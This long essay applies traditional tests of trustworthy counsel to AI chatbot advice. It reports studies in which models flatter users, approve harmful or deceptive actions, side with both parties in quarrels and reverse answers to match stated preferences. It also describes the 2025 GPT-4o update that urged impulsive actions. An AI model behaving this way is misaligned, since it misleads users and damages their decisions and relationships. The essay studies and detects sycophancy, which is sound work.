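# Traditional tests of trustworthy counsel and how well they work on AI advice

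## Judging an adviser when one cannot judge the advice

People mostly ask for advice on questions they cannot settle themselves, so they also lack the knowledge to judge the answer. A patient with back pain cannot check a surgeon's reasoning about the spine, but can notice where the surgeon trained, whether the surgeon earns more by operating, and whether a second surgeon agrees. These are signs, meaning features of an adviser or of advice that people take as evidence for or against trusting the advice. Religious communities, moral philosophers, journalists and doctors have collected such signs for more than two thousand years. The problem has taken a new form now that people consult AI chatbots about illness, money, work and marriage.

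The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds this problem in Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which players coached by top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers, so being good at a task may not make someone a better adviser on it. The article also cites a 2023 review of many studies, which found that people tend to follow advisers who seem expert, though such advisers may not be experts.

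### What counsel is, and how it fails

In *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on political authority, Hobbes separates counsel from command. A command rests on the speaker's will alone, while counsel rests on reasons drawn from the benefit to the person who hears it. Hobbes concludes that nobody is obliged to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. If someone promises to obey it, it becomes a command. He also writes that the counsellor "pretendeth only (whatsoever he intendeth)" the other person's good, where "pretend" meant "profess". Bad counsellors profess this just as good ones do, so the profession doesn't help the listener tell them apart.

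In book 2 of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle names three qualities that make listeners believe a speaker apart from any proof: good sense, good moral character and goodwill. He held that bad advice always comes from lacking at least one of them. An adviser without good sense forms a false opinion. One of bad character may hold a true opinion and not state it. One who is both sensible and upright may still lack goodwill toward the listener, and so fail to recommend the course he knows to be best. But Aristotle was writing for speakers, and on his account they win trust by being *thought* to have the three qualities, so they can also use his list to learn which signs of trustworthiness to produce.

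Hobbes is more useful to the listener because he sets conditions a counsellor has to meet. The counsellor's interests must not conflict with the listener's. The advice should come with firm reasoning, in plain words and as briefly as the evidence allows, without metaphors that stir up passion. The counsellor needs long experience of the kind of business in question, unless it has exact rules, as geometry does. Knowing the rule is then worth more than any amount of experience. Advice on dealings with another state also requires access to the letters and treaties. Someone with several counsellors does better to hear them separately, because in an assembly people echo an eloquent speaker or keep quiet for fear of giving offence.

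Hobbes also distrusts counsel that is "vehemently pressed", which he calls exhortation. He takes it as a sign that the adviser is serving himself, since nobody asked for the vehemence. He thinks exhortation is suited only to a crowd, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. A chatbot's user is always a single listener in this sense, which is an advantage if the user does interrupt and examine the reasons.

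### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman considers a novice who faces two experts with contradictory views. The novice has no opinions worth relying on about the disputed subject, so Goldman identifies five other kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from further experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

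Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of quick and smooth replies, because a practised debater or a coached witness can give them without knowing more. Agreement and credentials count as evidence only to the extent that the people who agree reached their view partly on their own, so a hundred followers who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence that he is right.

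An adviser's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But he thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can check. Novices can therefore recognise expertise from a record of correct predictions, even if they never acquire that expertise themselves.

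Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right criteria but denies that novices can apply them when it matters. To judge whether a scientific consensus is independent enough, one has to know how far scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, which also takes specialist knowledge. In a debate, a well-prepared industry spokesman will outperform an honest scientist who debates badly. On Levy's view, people can use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the criteria help least when someone doesn't know whom to trust or has trusted the wrong people from the start.

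This seems right about arguments and agreement, but it is less convincing about signs that require no knowledge of the subject. For example, a novice can see whether an adviser's answer changes when the listener voices a different wish.

### Three traditions of practical tests

Discernment is the religious practice of judging whether to trust an inner prompting, a vision or a teacher. Early Christian congregations needed it because travelling prophets arrived claiming to speak for God. Spiritual directors later needed it for people who reported visions or sudden callings, and Ignatius of Loyola's sixteenth-century rules are the best-known result. The practice was meant to keep people from obeying a voice that only sounded holy, whether it came from a fraud or from the believer's own wishes. Moralists worked on a secular version of the problem. Plutarch, for example, wrote an essay on how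 to tell a flatterer from a friend.

Journalists witness little of what they print, and their sources often want it printed. Reporters therefore name the source, ask how the source knows and find another one, which protects a newspaper from publishing a falsehood on one person's word. Reporters can also trust too little. A Reuters Institute paper (2026) on journalism and trust uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted.

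In medicine, a second opinion is an independent assessment by another physician. According to *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, American insurers began to require one before particular operations in the early 1970s to prevent unnecessary surgery, because surgery rates were excessive and varied by region. *Second opinion opportunity declined* reports that in December 2018 Germany gave patients in statutory insurance a free second opinion before an elective hysterectomy or tonsil operation. Insurers did not have to think surgeons dishonest to require a second opinion, because it guards against habit and honest error as well as greed. This makes it a closer model for AI than a test designed to expose liars.

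### How a chatbot comes to give advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled conversations with its chatbot Claude, roughly 38,000 out of 639,000, asked for personal guidance, such as questions beginning "Should I". Three quarters of these requests concerned health, careers, relationships or money. ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that people in public chat logs increasingly used chatbots as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026.

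Nobody writes ChatGPT's advice beforehand; the model learns how to respond through training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Engineers start with a base model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Some of those signals reflect correctness or safety. Others reflect whether people liked the response, and these can encourage sycophancy because people may like an answer for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests.

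Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions under which approval training has this effect. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised model, training reweights each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a response, $r$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training pressure. In an invented example, a user states a mistake, the base model endorses it in 30% of its responses, and endorsing it earns one unit more reward than correcting it. The share of endorsements rises to 54% at $\beta = 1$ and to 76% at $\beta = 2$. A reward gap in favour of agreement is enough to cause this, even if nobody is aiming at flattery, and stronger pressure makes it worse. If the gap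 favours correction, the same training reduces sycophancy.

The gap comes from the human raters. Developers fit the reward to people's choices between pairs of responses, so if raters on balance prefer the response that agrees with the user, the reward will reflect that preference. This can happen even if raters favour neither side of a debate, as long as they favour whichever side the user took. To measure how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the top-scoring response from larger and larger batches raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

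How strongly people prefer agreement is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between responses. Preferred responses were more validating than their rivals by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common outcome, and much of the preference was for validation of claims that deserved agreement. One subset of the data is more worrying for personal advice than these averages. On Chatbot Arena, an open site where the public votes between two models' responses, the more validating response to an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter won by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries, it lost by 2.3 points. Approval training can therefore produce sycophancy, and the amount depends on who is approving and on the question.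 It isn't the only cause. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days. A user's satisfaction with an answer is poor evidence that the answer is good, because satisfaction was part of what the training had optimised.

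A sycophantic system also fails differently from an ignorant one. Shapira and colleagues exclude from their definition of sycophancy the errors a model makes when it has no hint of the user's view. In Aristotle's terms, such errors are failures of good sense, while sycophancy resembles a failure of goodwill, though the mechanism behind it doesn't require ill will.

### What a user test has to do

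A user test turns a sign into something a user can check during or soon after a conversation, without expertise or access to the model. Users cannot observe a company's reward signals, so although Hobbes's condition about conflicting interests is sound, they can apply it only to what appears in the conversation or on the public record. The test also has to be quick, because few people will spend an hour verifying advice about a text message.

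A sign of trustworthiness has to be hard for the adviser to fake, and many of the old signs fail this test. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in the days of the sophists and in adversarial courts. Training models on user approval creates a similar market. If users reward a humble manner, or a blunt one, later models will tend to display it whether or not they have the quality it is supposed to indicate. The features easiest for a user to see are often the easiest for training to produce. Track records are hard to fake, but they take a lot of work to collect and go out of date as models change. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

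Last, the test has to separate good counsel from bad. Agreement alone is a poor test, because a good adviser also agrees with people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. But users would have to recognise those contexts to apply this standard, and a user who could always do so would have little need for the adviser.

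Every test makes mistakes of two kinds. A false alarm is a case where the test condemns good counsel, and a miss is a case where it passes bad counsel. The likelihood ratio measures how well a sign discriminates: it is how many times more often the sign appears with bad counsel than with good. Here is an invented example. A sign appears in 80% of bad counsel and 20% of good counsel, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and 1 piece of counsel in 100 is bad. Out of 10,000 pieces:

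| | Bad counsel | Good counsel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 80 | 1,980 (false alarms) | 2,060 |
| Sign absent | 20 (misses) | 7,920 | 7,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The chance that flagged advice is bad is 80 in 2,060, or about 4%, not 80%. Someone who refused everything the sign flagged would reject 1,980 good pieces of advice to avoid 80 bad ones. A flag still raises the chance that advice is bad from 1% to about 4%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.25%. At these rates, a flag justifies checking the advice further but not rejecting it outright.

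The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all counsel that is bad, and for AI advice that share varies by topic. Anthropic's automated grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If one treats every such conversation as bad counsel, which is crude, advice flagged by the same sign, with its ratio of 4, would have a 28% chance of being bad overall, 57% on relationships and 71% on spirituality. The rate of sycophancy was also higher in conversations where the user pushed back against Claude (18%) than in those where the user did not (9%). These figures date from spring 2026, and Anthropic reports that its next model halved the rate on relationships, so the chance that flagged advice is bad also changes with each release.

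Several weak signs can combine into strong evidence. Two signs with a ratio of 4 each multiply to 16, which would raise the 1% in the invented example to about 14%. This assumes that neither sign makes the other more likely among good counsel or among bad. Signs produced by the same training pressure will often violate that assumption. Lavish praise and easy agreement, for example, are likely to appear together, so a user who has noticed one learns less from noticing the other.

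## Flattery, and answers that change with the listener

Flattery is praise or agreement given to please someone, whether or not it is deserved, so a flatterer can be right by accident. A speaker can learn something about a speech from a friend's praise only if the friend would have criticised a worse one. A friend who would have praised any speech might use the same words, so a speaker who hears the praise only once can't tell which kind it is.

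Courtesy and comfort can look like flattery too. When a guest thanks the host for a lovely evening, both understand the remark as a convention, not a judgment of the evening. Comfort responds to how someone feels. A friend can tell a father who shouted at his son that anyone so tired would be short-tempered, and also tell him to apologise. The sympathy becomes flattery if the friend approves of the shouting or offers sympathy instead of the advice.

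### Plutarch's flatterer and the Buddha's

In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend", c. AD 100, trans. Frank Cole Babbitt, 1927), Plutarch fears the flatterer who is sober, busy and serious, and who denies that he flatters anyone. He worries less about the parasite who hangs around the kitchen hoping for dinner. Picking out the serious flatterer is like separating wheat from wild seeds of the same size and shape, because a fine sieve keeps both and a coarse one lets both through. The listener may likewise drive away a friend along with the flatterer (a false alarm), or keep a flatterer for fear of losing a friend (a miss).

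This flatterer works mainly by imitation. People make friends with those who share their tastes, so he adopts his target's tastes. He criticises what his target dislikes and praises what his target likes, with more enthusiasm than the target shows, and insists that these opinions come from judgement, not feeling. He follows the hounds with a hunter. To win over a studious young man, he grows a beard, wears a scholar's gown and talks about Plato's triangles, then gets rid of the beard and gown when a rich drinker comes along. Plutarch tells how Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, developed a passion for philosophy when Plato visited, and so many courtiers began drawing geometrical figures in dust that it filled the palace. The courtiers lost interest in geometry when Dionysius went back to wine, whereas Plato behaved the same way in Syracuse as he had in Athens.

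Plutarch therefore first advises watching whether a man's tastes stay the same over time and in different company. A flatterer changes like water poured from one vessel into another. But watching takes months, and the listener rarely sees how the man behaves with other people. In the next chapter Plutarch suggests a quicker test, pretending to change one's mind. If the listener criticises a mutual friend, the flatterer replies that he took a dislike to the man long ago. If the listener next praises the same friend, the flatterer is delighted and vouches for him. If the listener talks of retiring from politics, the flatterer agrees that it's high time, and if the listener then decides to stay, the flatterer agrees that a quiet life is inglorious. Plutarch has no use for a friend who nods whenever he nods, because "my shadow better performs that function".

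The trick works because the listener changes only his stated preference. If he had also reported that the mutual friend had stolen money, an honest companion might well have changed his opinion too. Likeness alone is also weak evidence of flattery. Plutarch mentions that Plato's companions picked up his stoop and Aristotle's companions picked up his lisp, probably without noticing.

Another of Plutarch's signs is which part of the listener the advice serves. He divides the soul into a reasoning side and an emotional, irrational side, and writes that the friend supports the first and the flatterer the second. The flatterer says, "Are you angry? Punish then." He tells a listener who wants something to buy it, and one who suspects someone to believe the suspicion. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits this description well.

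The sign is hard to use, because a furious person will struggle to notice that the advice is feeding the fury. Plutarch suggests watching the adviser in small matters, where he expects a flatterer to behave the same way. For example, when a man regrets promising money to a friend, the flatterer reminds him how many expenses he has. This consistency may hold for people, whose characters are fairly stable, but it is a less reliable assumption for chatbots, whose tendency to go along with the user varies a great deal by topic. To use the sign, the listener also has to know which of his own wishes is the worse one.

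The Sigalovada Sutta, a discourse in the Pali canon of early Buddhism, lists the flatterer among four kinds of enemy who pass for friends. The Buddha tells a householder, Sigala, that the flatterer has four marks. He approves of his friend's bad deeds, disapproves of his good ones, praises him to his face and speaks ill of him behind his back. Translations differ on the second mark, and in some the flatterer approves of the good deeds as well as the bad. On that reading his approval is worthless because it doesn't depend on the deed, which is the reason Plutarch gives. To check the last two marks, the friend needs a witness who can report what the flatterer tells other people. A chatbot's user can check without a witness by opening a new conversation and posing as someone else.

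### How often chatbots approve of what users do

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or was planning to do. Four were commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint, so newer models have since replaced all of these. GPT-4o sorted the replies, and the measure was the share that approved among those that clearly approved or disapproved.

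On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers approved of the action 39% of the time. The models' average approval rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%. (The paper's wording is "48% higher", but its chart labels give differences from the 39%, so these appear to be percentage points.) The researchers also took 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

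These averages leave out the many replies without a clear verdict. On the general requests, the typical model gave a clear verdict in only 885 of 3,027 cases. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways. The Reddit figure has another weakness as evidence of flattery, because a model that clears someone whom Reddit blamed may simply have different standards from Reddit's.

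### What approval does to the person who receives it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had blamed in one of four quarrels, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, each participant recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which had been instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve matters or change their own behaviour. The table gives the average rating after an approving reply minus the average after a disapproving one.

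| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approving ones. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

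Tone, whether warm and chatty or flat, had no detectable effect on either rating when the replies reached the same verdict. This is good evidence for treating courtesy and flattery separately, and it suggests that asking a chatbot to sound less friendly gives a user little protection.

Participants also rated the approving replies as 9 to 15% better in quality. They trusted the approving model's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Those who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but approval swayed both groups equally. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint they used such words about as often for the disapproving one. Plutarch's flatterer likewise presents his agreement as the result of judgement. A user's impression that a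 chatbot is impartial is therefore weak evidence that it is.

The experiments compare approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine any effect of approval with any opposite effect of criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, and the chatbots excused or condemned users automatically, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct. The two imagined-quarrel experiments are better evidence of harm because the approval there went to people whom a crowd had judged to be at fault.

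### Siding with both parties

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish flattery from unusual moral standards. They took 1,591 quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then gave a one-word verdict on the narrator of each version. A model that applies any consistent standard should clear one narrator and blame the other. In one pair, a parent told her daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid", and the daughter then refused to help her. GPT-4o cleared both narrators, while Gemini blamed the parent and cleared the daughter.

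On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B. The 48% average is much better evidence of flattery than the 51% figure in *Science*, because no set of values explains it.

One difficulty with the method is that a retelling can leave out the narrator's worst conduct, so clearing both narrators may be reasonable given what each version contains. The one-word format also rules out answers such as "neither of you was wrong", although the researchers started from quarrels in which the crowd had picked a side. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, audited the pairs and extended the test to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering. It found that R1 sided with both parties less often.

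ELEPHANT also scores ordinary replies for validating the user's feelings, hedging, and accepting the user's framing. These scores are harder to interpret. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that appropriate warmth and flattery affect them in the same way, so a model could improve its score by becoming cold. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation is sometimes the right response. The both-sides verdict avoids this problem and doesn't require a second model to judge whether a reply was too kind.

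Newer figures come from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). In May 2026, Klem and Peters ran 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs through both consumer apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) that researchers normally use. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
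| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Three of the four sided with both parties about twice as often in the app as through the API, while DeepSeek did so about half as often. Klem and Peters could not establish the cause of either difference. A rate measured through an API may therefore differ greatly from what app users encounter, which is one reason for users to run a test themselves.

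*Steering Clear of Sycophants*, in Genealogies of Modernity, recounts Machiavelli's view that a prince's only defence against flatterers was to let people know that the truth would not offend him. A user could try the same with a chatbot by asking it to be honest. When Cheng and colleagues tested this approach by instructing models to be less validating, the models stopped affirming anyone, including people who deserved it. When the researchers added "when it is appropriate to do so", the models applied the instruction to nearly every prompt or to hardly any.

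Rewriting the prompts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared as a party to the quarrel, changed how the models addressed people much more than it changed their verdicts. GPT-4o validated both sides in 29% of pairs instead of 69%, but it still cleared both in 35%, down from 40%. For the larger model Llama-3.3-70B, the rate of clearing both hardly changed (67% before and 68% after).

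### Plutarch's trick as a laboratory method

Users often ask for advice on plans, which have no opposing party to impersonate. For these cases, Jiang, Li and colleagues published a method very close to Plutarch's in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (August 2026). They wrote 600 topics in 12 areas of everyday advice, such as diet, personal finance and relationships. For each topic, they asked a model "Is this good or bad?" 30 times, with no hint of what the user thought. If at least 80% of the answers agreed, they took the majority answer as the model's own stance. They then asked the same question in a new conversation, but stated a preference opposite to that stance ("I prefer...", "I am considering..."), and collected another 30 answers. An answer that switched to the user's side counted as a reversal.

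In one respect, the trick works better on a chatbot than on a courtier. A courtier remembers what his patron liked last week and may suspect a trap. A model in a new conversation has no record of the earlier one unless the app supplies it, so it can't match its answers to the earlier ones. Constancy is therefore harder to fake than a blunt manner. A developer who trained a model to pass the test on all kinds of questions would end up with one whose answers really don't follow the user's wishes.

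Jiang and colleagues tested 17 models and collected 290,460 answers. The reversal rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. All eight commercial models had rates of 17.5% or lower, but only two of the nine open-weight models did. Topic mattered almost as much as the model. Across all models, reversals were most common on education (39%), relationships and the workplace (32% each) and consumer choices (31%). They were rarest on the environment (7%), health (13%) and civic norms (14%).

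More capable models reversed less. Jiang and colleagues measured capability by scores on LMArena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and had scores for 12 of the models. The models voters liked best were therefore also the steadier ones, which counts against any simple claim that popular models must be pliable. But 12 models is a small sample, and the more capable ones were mostly newer commercial products, which differ from the small open-weight models in many other ways.

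Some of the reversals are probably not flattery. A topic passes the 80% filter if a model answers "good" in 24 of 30 neutral trials. The model answered "bad" in the other 6 with no user to please, so chance alone could produce reversals in up to a fifth of the later answers on such a topic. Chance may therefore explain most of a 5% reversal rate, but it can't explain most of a 50% rate.

A stated preference probably also gives the adviser a reason to change the answer sometimes. Jiang and colleagues argue that it adds no relevant information, which is convincing for one of their own examples, whether it is good to clean up after one's pets. It is less convincing for a consumer choice, where what someone enjoys is part of what would benefit them. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models change their answers most on topics that sound personal, and on some of those topics doing so may be good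 advice.

The study also tested whether software could recognise a reversal from the reply alone, without seeing the question or the model's neutral stance. Detectors were scored on how often they ranked a randomly chosen reversal as more suspicious than a randomly chosen steady answer, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 70% across the five model families. Two general-purpose language models with no special training for the task averaged 59% and 54%. Every detector was close to guessing on GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newest models in the study. Detectors did better when trained on several model families at once, reaching 79% on OpenAI's models and 87% on an unfamiliar open-weight family, so reversals do leave some trace in the text.

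Jiang and colleagues deliberately made the task harder by forbidding replies to open with phrases such as "Your preference is valid", so tailoring may be easier to spot in real replies. Still, someone who reads one well-argued answer, with no second answer to compare it with, has little chance of seeing that the AI would have argued the opposite to a different listener.

### A reversal test for users

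In a reversal test, the user asks the same question again but states the opposite preference, to see whether the answer changes to match. A user deciding whether to lend money to a relative won't ask 60 times, but can ask twice. Suppose Dana's brother wants to borrow £8,000 to start a food van.

1. Dana writes down the facts once: the sum is half of her savings, her brother has run a kitchen for six years, and the bank has turned him down. She ends with a question that has a yes or no answer: "Is this a sound loan?"
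2. She turns off the app's memory, opens a new conversation, pastes in the text and adds, "I'm hoping the answer is yes."
3. She opens another new conversation, pastes in the same text and adds, "I'm hoping the answer is no."
4. She compares the two verdicts and ignores differences in tone.

The wording is deliberate. A loan that Dana resents may damage the relationship, so "I'd rather not lend it" could be a reason not to lend, but her hope for a certain answer doesn't affect whether the loan is sound. If the question is about a quarrel, the user can instead tell the story twice, once as each party, as ELEPHANT did, provided both versions contain the same facts.

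If Dana gets a yes when she hoped for yes and a no when she hoped for no, the model has appeared to follow her. The chance of this result is

$$P(\text{follows}) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{hopes for yes}) \times P(\text{no} \mid \text{hopes for no})$$

Suppose one model answers yes 90% of the time, whatever Dana hopes. By chance, it appears to follow her in 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% of paired trials. A second, more pliable model also answers yes 90% of the time when she hopes for yes, but it answers no 52% of the time when she hopes for no, about as often as the most pliable models in Jiang and colleagues' study reversed their answers. This model appears to follow her in 0.90 × 0.52 = 47% of paired trials.

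| Result of one pair | Steady model | Pliable model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers match the stated hope | 9% | 47% | 5.2 |
| Any other result | 91% | 53% | 0.58 |

Suppose that before the test Dana puts the chance that the model is pliable on questions like hers at 25%. If both answers match her hopes, the model fails the test and the chance rises to about 63%. If they don't, it passes and the chance falls to about 16%. One failure is therefore a good reason to distrust the verdict. A pass is only mildly reassuring, and it takes about three of them to offset one failure.

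Two failures out of two would give a ratio of about 27 if the pairs were independent. But if Dana reuses the same text, they are only partly independent, because an odd phrase in it could affect every answer. She would learn more by running the second pair on a related question, such as whether £4,000 would be a sound loan.

The test is much weaker at detecting mildly pliable models. If the model answered no 20% of the time when Dana hoped for no, instead of the steady model's 10%, it would appear to follow her in 18% of pairs, and the ratio would be only 2. Most of the commercial models in the study were closer to this than to the pliable model in the table. One pair can expose a chatbot that changes its answer to suit the listener about half the time, but will usually miss one that does so occasionally.

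### What defeats the test

New information is the most common cause of false alarms. People who restate a question with the opposite preference tend to add reasons for it. If Dana's second version mentions that her brother never repaid an earlier loan, a good adviser should change the answer. Asking both versions in one conversation causes a similar problem, because the adviser then takes its first answer into account when giving the second. Pasting the same text into separate conversations and changing only the stated preference avoids both problems.

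Random variation also produces false alarms, especially on close questions. A model that says yes at random half the time, whatever the user thinks, will appear to follow the user in a quarter of all pairs. Klem and Peters ran each of their prompts three times in real apps, using a fresh conversation each time. The both-sides result was the same all three times in 91% of cases, but their scores for tone and framing agreed in only 76%. Short verdicts are therefore safer to compare than general impressions.

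A change of pronoun or tone can also flip a model's moral verdict, as Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, points out in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. This is a particular risk when the test swaps roles, because the pronouns have to change. A user who tries several pairs of questions can separate flattery from chance by comparing how often the model gives the hoped-for answer to both questions in a pair with how often it gives the unwelcome answer to both. A steady model produces these two kinds of mismatch equally often, while a pliable one mostly produces the pleasing kind. A model that mostly produced the displeasing kind would be contradicting the user automatically, which is no better as advice.

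Stored memory can cause the test to miss flattery. Many chatbot apps keep notes on their users and give them to the model in later conversations. If the notes record that the user has been excited about the food van for months, both conversations contain the same hint, and a pliable model may answer yes twice and appear consistent. This is a practical worry because a matching profile of the user was found to raise inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Klem and Peters mention memory among the features that could make apps behave differently from APIs, but they didn't test it separately. A user who can't turn memory off could run the test from a fresh account.

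The test also misses flattery that leaves the verdict unchanged. A chatbot can advise against the loan in both conversations and still tell the user each time how wise and generous she is. It can also accept a false assumption that appears in both versions, such as that the brother's only alternative is unemployment. On the ELEPHANT pairs, GPT-5 cleared both parties only 22% of the time, yet in its longer replies it accepted both parties' framing of the quarrel 81% of the time. A user who compared only the verdicts would usually have found it consistent. To catch the false assumption, Dana would have to reverse it as well as the hope, which she can do only if she has recognized it as an assumption.

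## Counsel that asks nothing of the listener

A chatbot could give Dana the same verdict on the loan whatever she hopes for, and still never ask her to do anything she would rather avoid. A demand here means any unwelcome thing that advice asks of the listener, such as to apologise, change a habit, wait, work harder or give something up. Some advisers go for months without making a demand, which religious writers and moralists took as a sign of bad counsel.

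Counsel can demand something of listeners without instructing them, because telling people that they behaved badly already gives them something to do. In their live chats, Cheng and colleagues told the disapproving chatbot not to suggest an apology unless the user asked about one. Its users still ended up more willing to repair the quarrel than users of the approving chatbot.

### Prophets of peace

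In *Jeremiah 23*, the Hebrew prophet attacks rival prophets who tell stubborn people, "No harm will come to you." He complains that they encourage evildoers, "so that no one turns from his wickedness". If God had spoken to them, he argues, they would have turned the people from their evil ways. Jeremiah thus treats their failure to ask anything of their listeners as evidence that God did not speak to them.

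In *Jeremiah, Chapter 28*, translated by the US Catholic bishops (USCCB), Jeremiah wears a wooden yoke to show that Judah must submit to Babylon. The prophet Hananiah announces in the temple that God has broken Babylon's power, and that the exiles and the looted temple vessels will be back within two years. Jeremiah answers "Amen", since he would like this to be true. But he says that earlier prophets foretold war, disaster and pestilence, and that people can recognise a prophet of peace only when his word comes true. Nothing in Hananiah's manner showed that he was a false prophet. Enter the Bible's *Jeremiah and Hananiah the False Prophet* points out that he uses the proper formula ("Thus says the Lord"), performs a symbolic act by breaking the yoke, and appears in the text simply as "the prophet".

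Jeremiah's rule requires more proof for welcome messages than for unwelcome ones. This makes sense if people suffer for delivering unwelcome messages, as Micaiah did when he warned King Ahab against a battle that the king's other prophets had blessed. But the rule doesn't much help someone who has to decide today, because Hananiah's promise would take two years to check. It also requires too little proof from prophets of doom, whose audiences may enjoy such predictions.

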